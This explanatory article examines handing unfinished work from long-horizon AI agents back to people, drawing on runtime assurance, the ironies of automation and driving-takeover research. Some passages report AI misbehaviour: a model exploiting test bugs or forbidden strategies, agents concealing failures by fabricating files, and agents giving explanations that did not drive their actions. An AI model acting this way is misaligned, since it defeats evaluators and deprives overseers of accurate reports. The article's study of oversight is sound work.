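# Handing open-ended cognitive work back from AI agents to people as a fallback

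## What it means to make a person the fallback for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a large language model at its core, that works towards a goal through a series of actions. It searches files, writes and runs code, calls other programs, and uses the results to choose its next step. A long-horizon agent does this on tasks that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. Partway through some of these tasks, the agent gets stuck or makes a damaging mistake, or its operator stops trusting it and switches it off. The usual plan is for a person to take over. That person is the fallback, the engineering term for whatever takes control when the main system fails or loses its operator's trust. A handback is the return of the unfinished task to the person, and a takeover is the person assuming control and continuing the work.

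### Runtime assurance

Engineers who build aircraft, spacecraft and vehicles have a well-developed theory of fallbacks called runtime assurance, which lets them use a controller that nobody has managed to verify. A monitor checks the state of the system and the commands of this primary controller. Safe commands pass through unchanged. When a command would lead to danger, a switch gives control to a backup that the engineers trust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can change that controller without verifying everything again.

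The primary controller can also be a person with a machine as the fallback, which is the reverse of the arrangement for AI agents discussed here. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit warning sounded and the instructor called three times over the radio. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

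The original example of the design is the Simplex architecture, which was already 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) appeared. A decision module switches between an advanced controller and a simpler baseline controller, and engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance. *Certified Control* (2021) defines the switching rule using two sets of states. The safe region contains the states that exclude outcomes such as collisions. The recovery region is a smaller set within it, containing the states from which the baseline controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The switch has to happen while the system is still in the recovery region.

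A car driving at a wall shows the difference. With distance d to the wall, speed v and maximum braking a, the car can still stop only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can save it, because braking at one g it would need about 100 metres to stop. They also stress that a safe set is defined only for a particular controller, so fitting the car with weaker brakes would shrink the set. The states from which recovery is possible therefore depend on both the system and its backup, including when the backup is a person.

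Any backup must be available when the system switches to it, act before the system leaves the recovery region, and perform competently from the state in which it takes control. That state is often bad, because a fault triggered the switch.

### Why an agent has no obvious automatic backup

Aircraft meet these demands with fairly simple machinery because flight safety can be defined by limits on measurable quantities, such as a minimum of 30 metres between two aircraft, and a computer can use the laws of motion to predict where a recovery manoeuvre will end. Vehicles can also wait safely in certain states. Hobbs and colleagues list a ground vehicle at rest, a fixed-wing aircraft flying loiter circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Automated cars can similarly perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The backup does not have to complete the journey in any of these cases.

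When an agent is halfway through rewriting a large codebase, no inequality defines whether the code is still recoverable. A test suite checks only some of the code's behaviour, and no law of motion predicts where the next twenty edits will lead. The closest equivalent to an aircraft's loiter circle is to stop the agent and restore the last saved version. This works for a good deal of coding work and loses only the discarded edits. It does not help when the agent has already sent messages, altered a live database or deleted the only copy of something, or when somebody needs the finished result by a certain date. Finding a fallback is harder for a research project. Halting the project may harm nobody, but the agent's job was to decide which results to believe and which experiment to run next, and no simpler program can do that.

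A copy of the same model may be a poor fallback for an AI agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting the agent can help on the tasks with mixed results, but a copy will also fail the tasks that the agent failed every time. A different model might succeed on those, but an operator who has stopped trusting one unverified system gains limited assurance from a second.

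The engineering literature does not remove the obstacle either. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably avoided collisions among F-16s. That result still requires a safety property that a computer can check, such as "do not collide", and "do sound research" is not one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for physical systems that contain large general-purpose AI models, keeps a verified safe controller in its design, but nobody has such a controller for open-ended cognitive work. Operators name a person as the fallback largely by elimination, before anyone has shown that the person meets the three demands.

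### Approval, interruption and takeover

The phrase "human oversight" obscures this gap because it covers acts that require very different things of a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

Approval is the smallest of these acts. The agent pauses before a step, such as deleting a folder, and the person allows or refuses it. The agent keeps the work either way. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention.

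Interruption means pausing or stopping the agent. To interrupt well, a person needs to recognise that something is wrong but doesn't need to know how to fix it. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 deployed agent systems and distinguished interruption from takeover, in which the user takes control of the agent's environment, such as its browser, or of steps in its workflow. They also point out that a system handing work back must deal with actions in progress. It can abort at once, finish the current step or roll back recent changes, and each choice leaves the person with a different starting state.

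Taking over requires much more. The person must know the task's goal, its present state, what has been decided and why, and what has already failed. They must also be able to do the work.

Rules on oversight mostly concern approval and interruption. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the European Union's AI Act requires that overseers be able to monitor a system for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its outputs, intervene, and reverse, override or disregard those outputs. A person could do all of this and still be unable to continue the agent's work, for example by writing the next function in a program. Approving an agent's actions could in principle prepare someone to take over, since a careful approver keeps track of the agent's goals, current state and earlier actions. But Mitchell and colleagues judge that current interfaces do not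 give enough support for this, and a person who approves out of habit learns little that would help later.

### How long agents work unaided

How much work a person would have to take over depends on the length of the tasks that agents attempt. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and METR says it is not how long an agent can act alone. METR also says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

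Recent estimates of time horizons are large and imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, and METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, or used forbidden strategies, more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs.

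METR published its newest results, an update on public models, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also added tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

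Agents succeed less often on everyday work than these horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of the benchmark forecasts, uses company data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart showed four hours for Mythos Preview at the same success rate. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length using human testers who have little background in each task and work more slowly than experts doing familiar work. The critique allows up to a factor of ten for this and still finds a gap.

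The disagreement is not very important for planning a fallback, because on either set of figures people give agents tasks well beyond the length that the agents finish dependably, so handbacks are routine. The figures cannot show the rate of rare failures in a mature system. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, almost none of them faulty. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves collaboration.

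### The time condition and the capacity condition

Two inequalities turn the demands on a backup into something that an operator can check. The first concerns a single handback:

detection + alert + orientation + action ≤ time before harm.

Detection is the time from the fault until a person or system notices it. Alert is the time until the warning reaches a person who is free to respond. Orientation is the time that person needs to work out what is going on, and action is the time needed to bring the task to a safe state. In the F-16, detection and alert took seconds but did not help, because an unconscious pilot cannot orient himself.

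Suppose an agent is converting a live customer database to a new format and stops with half the records converted. The nightly billing run starts six hours after the fault and will charge the wrong amounts if the records are still mixed. Detection takes one hour, the alert 15 minutes, orientation three hours and the repair two. The total is six hours and 15 minutes, so the fallback fails, even though a competent person was available and did nothing wrong. If the operator could have postponed the billing run, the same person would have had plenty of time. Orientation can take days when it is safe for the agent to stop, but it is hard for a person to finish in time when harm is still approaching after the agent has stopped.

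The capacity condition concerns all handbacks together:

handbacks per hour × hours per handback ≤ people available.

In another invented example, a company runs 200 agents, each agent hands work back once every 20 hours, and each handback takes a person two hours. The agents produce ten handbacks an hour, which create 20 hours of work, so 20 people are fully occupied with handbacks. If the agents run day and night, keeping 20 people on duty all week requires 84 people on 40-hour contracts.

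Even 20 people are too few, because handbacks arrive irregularly. A team with no slack never clears the queue that forms in a busy hour, and the wait uses up some of the time left to prevent harm. The delay is worse if one fault forces the company to stop all 200 agents at once, because the 20 people then need 20 hours to clear 400 hours of work. Better agents do not necessarily reduce the number of people needed. If each agent hands back once in 100 hours, but each handback takes ten hours to pick up because more unfamiliar work has built up, the company still needs 20 people.

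According to a report in the Russian technology press, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Agents worked about 46 hours per researcher per day, equal to 5.7 eight-hour days. At the invented rate of one two-hour handback for every 20 agent hours, handbacks would take up more than half of each researcher's working day.

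Whether real people can satisfy the two conditions depends on whether they have the context, can work at the required speed and scale, and have kept their skills. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In a handback, the agent made those attempts, not the person taking over. That person must get oriented within the time the task allows, and people must do this for every agent that fails at the same time. They also need skill, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation itself erodes it. If a person's skill has faded, the recovery region is smaller, and a switch that would once have come early enough may come too late.

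## The theoretical case from the ironies of automation

The argument that automation erodes the skills of its human backup comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, where a computer keeps quantities such as temperature and flow at their targets and an operator is expected to step in when something goes wrong. It defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate, including taking over in abnormal conditions.

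### Skill, knowledge and working storage

Bainbridge begins with manual control. An experienced operator can move a process from one level of output to another with a few actions, and the output settles smoothly at its new value. An inexperienced operator repeatedly overshoots, so the output swings around the target. The difference is largely in the size and timing of each adjustment, and these skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a computer run the plant may therefore have become an inexperienced one. If he takes over, he may start the process oscillating and then struggle to tell whether the original fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. Correcting his mistakes also adds to his workload, when a plant in trouble needs an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average.

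Finding the fault also requires knowing how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people build this knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing the results, and that they can recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute because, without practice, learners have no framework for understanding the material. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were benefiting from the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

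Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge calls this knowledge working storage. It consists of predictions and decisions the operator has made and will need again, rather than raw readings. For example, an operator might know that a tank will be full in 20 minutes and that a certain valve must be open by then. This knowledge takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly takes over from a computer has no time to do this, and if he has to act quickly, he acts on very little information.

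Having an operator watch constantly does not reliably keep him ready to take over. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

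Even a fully alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the designers installed it to decide faster than a person, take more dimensions into account and apply more precise criteria. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the designers automated them because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how far to trust the operator's judgement. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". An operator who disagrees with the computer also needs to trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement starts. This is possible only if the computer uses methods and a speed that the operator can follow, which may not be the most efficient way to run the plant.

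Automatic control can also hide a failure. A controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, and the operator then takes over a plant that is already beyond control. In runtime assurance terms, the switch to the backup happens after the system has left the recovery region.

### Matching the fallback to the speed of failure

Bainbridge proposed a rule for when people can serve as backups, based on how fast the process can fail and how much it costs to stop.

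Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop, so a person or a machine must keep them stable. A person can do this if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Some failures, as in a pressurised water reactor, happen within seconds, with no earlier change to warn an attentive operator. These require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process.

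When the time available to respond is between seconds and minutes, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. This requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator, and designers who understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response takes more separate actions than a person can perform in the time available, the system must perform some of them.

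The rule applies fairly directly to AI agents. An agent that drafts a document in an isolated folder can stop. A person may be able to rescue a half-finished data conversion if the next job that uses the data can wait. But an agent with permission to make payments or delete a live database can do all its damage before anyone reads the alert. By Bainbridge's rule, that agent's operator needs an automatic block on those actions or should not grant the permission.

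Bainbridge's rule covers less than a handback requires. She asked whether a person could stabilise a process, shut it down or diagnose its fault. Someone who takes over from an agent may have to do all three and then finish the work.

### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems), later described in more general terms what Bainbridge's operator lacks. Situation awareness, in Endsley's 1995 definition as reported on IEEE's *Situational Awareness* page, is the perception of the elements in an environment, the comprehension of their meaning and the projection of their likely future status. When a programmer takes over a database conversion, a progress display could let her perceive that 40 of 90 tables are in the new format. She might still not comprehend that the other 50 are waiting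 because their dates are ambiguous, or project that tonight's billing run will misread them.

Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identified attention and working memory as critical limits on forming situation awareness. A handback strains both, because the person must learn the task's history while dealing with the fault that stopped the agent.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse when they must take over work that automation has been doing. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the problem into trouble detecting that the system has failed and trouble understanding its state. These correspond to the detection and orientation terms in the time condition for a handback. Researchers usually attribute the problem to a combined loss of skill and situation awareness. Skill fades over a long period without practice,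 but a person can lose track of a task within an hour of handing it to a machine. People at a company that has used agents for only a week could therefore already be out of the loop, even though their skills are intact.

### Accidents and the limits of the theory

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, returned to Bainbridge's argument after more than three decades of accidents. He matched her predictions to individual accidents, including some he had helped investigate.

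One accident took place on a cruise ship carrying 4,454 people. The captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the system's steering limit to silence an alarm, which allowed larger turns. They then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge, and within minutes the turns grew. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators learn to do when automation behaves strangely. His corrections made the turns larger until the ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The captain and staff captain ran back and steadied the ship.

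Strauch reads the accident as the oscillation that Bainbridge described, and the resemblance is close. The accident is weaker evidence for her claim that skills fade without use, because even a mate in perfect practice would not have known the two facts that explained the ship's behaviour. For a handback from an AI agent, the missing context is arguably the more useful lesson. The second mate took over from a machine without being told how other people had set it up.

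In another case, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with increasingly large inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft entered a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control only seconds before it would have hit the sea. The automation had masked how serious the problem was, as Bainbridge had warned, and then returned control just as the aircraft was about to dive.

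Strauch doubts that anyone will resolve the ironies soon. Since no developer can show that a complex system is free of faults, regulators, companies and the public will keep demanding a human backup, who will have human weaknesses. He also argues that because training costs a company money and earns it none, designers keep adding functions that operators never fully learn. After a Boeing 777 slowed too much on approach and crashed at San Francisco in 2013, investigators found that the airline had discouraged its pilots from flying by hand, even occasionally. Strauch quotes Endsley's term "automation conundrum" for the general pattern that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information and be able to take over.

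According to Strauch, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States when Bainbridge wrote, but as of 2017 the country's most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet was the 2013 crash. He credits better hardware and software, procedures, oversight and training for much of the improvement. Automation can therefore make an activity safer overall while leaving people poorly prepared for the failures that remain. Bainbridge predicted trouble when people take over, and a falling accident rate does not contradict that. A collection of accidents also cannot show how often takeovers fail, because investigators seldom write long reports about successful ones.

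Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, criticise human factors research itself for treating people as components that perform less consistently than machines. Designers who think this way use training, procedures and automation to reduce variation in what people do. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems work largely because people vary what they do, filling the gaps between the work designers imagined and the work that arises. They describe anaesthetists who had to reconfigure a new patient monitor before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

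Bainbridge had already seen part of this when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker say that she did not explicitly address the substitution principle, the common assumption that a new device can replace one part of a system without changing the rest. Substitution works only where the parts do not interact. The usual plan for a failed agent relies on this assumption, since it treats the person and the agent as interchangeable. But an agent that has worked on a program for a day has chosen the program's structure, tools and names, so the person who takes over gets a different job from the one the agent was given. Hollnagel and Dekker's essay is a conceptual argument supported by examples. It gives a reason to value improvisation in a fallback, but it doesn't show that improvisation can make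 up for missing knowledge.

### Generative AI and agents

Bainbridge's operators controlled physical processes. Endsley argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI, and that AI's focus on cognitive tasks adds new difficulties, including understanding the AI. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) compared decades of research on automation in more detail with studies of people using AI to program, write and design.

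Simkute and colleagues found that the user's role moves from producing work to evaluating it, much as the plant operator's moved from controlling to monitoring. Programmers reported trouble finding mistakes in code they had not written, because they had no intuition about where a bug might be. Some could not tell whether an error was their own or the tool's. Bainbridge expected the same uncertainty in an operator whose process is oscillating. Simkute and colleagues also review an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, more often failed to complete their tasks than programmers using ordinary autocomplete. The Copilot users who finished were no faster.

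Users also lose information that they would have picked up by doing the work. When paper mills moved operators into control rooms, the operators lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults in the machinery. Programmers who get an answer from an AI tool miss the competing answers and arguments they would have read on a question-and-answer site. A person who takes over from an agent also hasn't seen the alternatives it discarded, unless the agent recorded them and the person reads the record.

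Simkute and colleagues add that automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. The tools in their review did well on short, repetitive code but helped little with breaking a large problem into parts, and their longer suggestions contained subtle errors that a human programmer would not usually make. Much of this evidence is about assistants that completed a few lines at a time. Agents now plan and carry out much longer tasks, so the boundary between easy and hard has moved a long way. But people still receive the work that the agent could not finish, and that work is likely to become harder as agents improve.

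Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument from single suggestions to agents, and from performance on one task to a person's abilities over time. An overseer needs vigilance, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People exercise these abilities when they look for evidence, compare explanations and solve problems, but agents take over much of this activity. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people become less able to oversee agents the longer they use them.

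The decline could also affect the agents. Developers often train models on human approval and judge deployed agents by signs of user satisfaction. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads well. If developers count this as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which overseers will scrutinise even less. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but do not demonstrate it in a deployed system.

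The slogan combines overseeing an agent with no longer doing the work oneself. People lose skill because they stop doing the work, not because they oversee an agent, and they would lose it just as surely if they delegated everything and oversaw nothing. A company could hand the work back to the agent's overseer, who has followed at least some of the task but may be out of practice, or to a colleague who still does such work by hand but knows nothing about this particular task. It may have to choose whether it would rather make up for lost practice or for missing knowledge of the task during a handback.

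Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and its user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. They support their claim that overseers' skills decline with users' reports of their own difficulties and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak support for a general claim about overseers. Measurements of skill after practice stops are a better test, and the position paper mostly explains how the decline could happen.

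### Where agent work differs from a process plant

People can often pause an agent's work, which most weakens the parts of Bainbridge's argument that depend on time. While the files stay unchanged, a person can spend an afternoon building the understanding of the situation that a plant operator had to build in minutes. Oscillation is also less of a risk, because the person can test each change and undo it before trying another. Bainbridge wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

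More time does not by itself give people the knowledge they need, though. Strauch describes a pipeline that ruptured in Michigan in 2010. For more than 17 hours, its controllers in Edmonton attributed the alarms to a harmless break in the flow of oil inside the pipe. The supervisors they called in accepted this diagnosis, and the controllers twice restarted the pumps, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. They had far longer than Bainbridge's several minutes and still did not find the fault. A person who misunderstands a paused agent's work can likewise spend days developing the wrong explanation.

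A pause also begins only when somebody calls for it. Agents may hide problems for longer than a plant controller does, because they have more ways to work around an obstacle. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by substituting other sources for those they could not reach, or by fabricating files. By the time someone stops such an agent, it may have taken many more steps that depend on the faulty one.

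Text records help with a different part of the problem by letting people check work after it is done. Operators of a process plant can't rerun a past reaction, but an agent's files, commands and messages can survive in its trajectory, the recorded sequence of what it did. A person can then compare two versions of a program or repeat a calculation. If this slower check is good enough, Bainbridge's impossible task no longer has to be done in real time.

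The record helps less with working storage, the conclusions a person has already drawn. Someone who reads that an agent tried three repairs still may not know which result should change the next attempt. The volume is also a problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe agent records as dense, lengthy and spread across components that can change or disappear, so that even a question such as why the agent changed its plan may have no practical answer. At OpenAI's October rate of about 46 agent hours per researcher per day, a researcher who spent ten minutes reading the record of each hour would read for seven hours and 40 minutes a day.

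Summaries would cut that time, but people might understand less. Bainbridge cited research showing that people remember information better when they have had to process its meaning. She speculated that operators might learn little about the plant from a display they could absorb without thinking. The same concern applies to a polished progress report from an agent.

An agent can also answer questions, which no plant controller of 1983 could do. This could make its decisions easier to trace, because someone taking over can ask which options the agent rejected, where it was unsure and what it would try next, without reading every step. How much this helps depends on the reason for the handback. An agent that has run out of ideas may still give a useful account of what it tried. If the operator stopped the agent because its behaviour looked deceptive, its account is suspect too. An agent that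 misunderstood the task will probably explain its work in terms of the same misunderstanding.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions, and that an explanation can anchor the listener to the agent's view of the problem. In these cases, explanations make monitoring harder because the person must check both the work and a persuasive explanation of it. The text record offers some protection, since the person can compare the explanation with the commands the agent ran, but doing so uses up part of the time the explanation saved.

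Bainbridge's fear about the next generation becomes more serious when the person has never done the task. The first monitors she described had once run their plants by hand, but agents let people start work they could not have done themselves, so there may never be a skilled first generation. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an agent may never develop the foundations of expertise in it. They add that experts also rely too much on AI just outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover.

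The effect depends on who delegated the work and why. A statistician who gives an agent a routine analysis to save an hour is in the position of Bainbridge's former operator, and regular practice could preserve her ability to take over. A sales manager who delegates the same analysis because he never learned statistics has no such skill to preserve. Pausing the agent gives him time to read its trajectory, but he still cannot judge whether the method was sound. His company would have to name somebody else as the fallback.

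## Experiments on how quickly and how well people take back control

If Bainbridge and Endsley are right, people who have left their work to a machine should be slow to take it back and do it badly at first. Experimenters can test this by ending the automation at a chosen moment and recording what people do next. They have mostly used cars, because manufacturers are building vehicles that drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over when conditions change. While the car drives itself, the driver can read or watch a film.

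### The standard driving experiment

A volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the automation steers and controls the speed. The experimenter gives the volunteer something else to do, such as reading a newspaper or playing a game on a tablet. Then an alert sounds, perhaps because crashed cars are blocking the lane ahead, and the simulator records when the volunteer first turns the wheel or presses the brake. Takeover time is the time from the alert, or from the critical event if there is no alert, to this first action. The time budget is the time from the alert until it is too late to act, for example because the car has reached the obstacle.

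*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to find out what makes people take back control faster or slower. The table shows the average differences.

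| Condition | Compared with | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget | Short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Task on a handheld device | No handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the alert | Awake with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | +0.29 s |
| Alert the driver can anticipate | Unexpected alert | −0.54 s |
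| Alert | No alert | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration | Visual alert only | −1.41 s |

The differences for closed eyes, traffic, expected alerts and type of alert each rest on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take back control more slowly when they have more time to do it, which makes takeover time hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can act from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before touching the controls. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent, but several of the studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low takeover time. They recommend giving drivers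 more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, and preparing and training them to take over.

Holding a device has a large effect because drivers have to put it down before they can reach for the steering wheel. In another experiment by members of the same group, drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to notice and process the alert. This movement therefore accounts for part of the well-known takeover time of two or three seconds.

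Average takeover times also obscure the extreme cases, which matter most for safety. Across 397 results, the standard deviation of takeover times rose with the mean (r = 0.82), so conditions that slow people down also make them less predictable. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Studies also tended to leave out people who never responded, because they had no takeover time, so the published averages are too low.

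### First response and recovered control

A driver can touch the brake before regaining control of the car. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) tracked 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway for a minute after the automation switched off. In one drive, it switched off after every six minutes of automated driving, and in another, whenever the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds.

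Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds. Corrections then rose sharply and the car wandered more within its lane, until the steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues interpret the few early corrections as a sign that drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to really resume control. This is compatible with the average of 2.72 seconds because the two figures measure different events, and Merat's drivers had no obstacle to avoid at that moment. The burst of corrections looks a little like the overshooting of Bainbridge's inexperienced operator. Merat's drivers had been driving for more than ten years, however, so a few minutes away from the controls may be enough to disturb a skill that is otherwise intact.

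Drivers kept their eyes on the road more steadily after the regular switch-offs, and Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect to. But the irregular switch-offs happened because the driver was looking away from the road, so inattention could explain the difference just as well.

The 40-second figure is also less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of cognitive load on drivers’ State and task performance*, note that Merat's group identified the plateau by looking at the graphs and had no statistically significant result for the stabilisation time. They devised a statistical rule for finding when a measurement stops changing steadily, and applied it to 38 drivers who had done a memory task during automated driving and then received a ten-second countdown to manual control. On the motorway,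 the car's position in its lane took up to 22 seconds to settle, with the longest times after the more demanding memory tasks. Drivers' heart rates took 20 to 30 seconds to stabilise. By either estimate, 22 seconds or 40, recovering control takes several times as long as the typical first response.

Drivers taking back control recover some parts of driving sooner than others. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* (Pampel, Large and colleagues) uses a standard division of driving into three levels. At the control level, the driver keeps the car in its lane and at a suitable speed, mostly without conscious thought. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres such as overtaking, and strategic decisions concern the route. The paper reviews earlier experiments, which found that four seconds' notice was usually enough for the control level. Longer notice helped with tactical decisions. For example,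 drivers approaching a closed lane moved over in better time with eight seconds' notice than with four.

Pampel and colleagues gave 16 drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice of a non-urgent handback. After the longer notice, drivers controlled their speed better during the next minute and showed more appropriate awareness of the traffic. Playing a tablet game beforehand made both worse, but drivers who had played it kept their lane better for the first ten seconds. Because the sample was so small, the experiment gives only modest support to the idea that people need more notice for decisions than for steering.

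### Takeover without urgency

Most experiments test takeovers in dangerous situations, but a car will often return control for a routine reason, such as an approaching motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, therefore asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing was wrong, sometimes while they were watching the system and sometimes while they were reading a newspaper. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, and were longer and more variable when drivers were reading.

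Eriksson and Stanton conclude that if a manufacturer bases its time budget on emergency experiments, perhaps seven seconds, it will rush drivers who have no need to hurry, and they may swerve or brake harshly. They want designers to accommodate the whole range of response times instead of the mean or median. But a driver who took 25.7 seconds under no pressure might have acted much faster in an emergency, so the longest times don't show how quickly people can take back control.

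### How much time to allow

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a takeover time that applies in all situations. They identified 23 factors that affect it, many of them interrelated. The direction of some effects is unsettled. For age, one experiment found older drivers slower than younger ones, another found no significant difference, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect.

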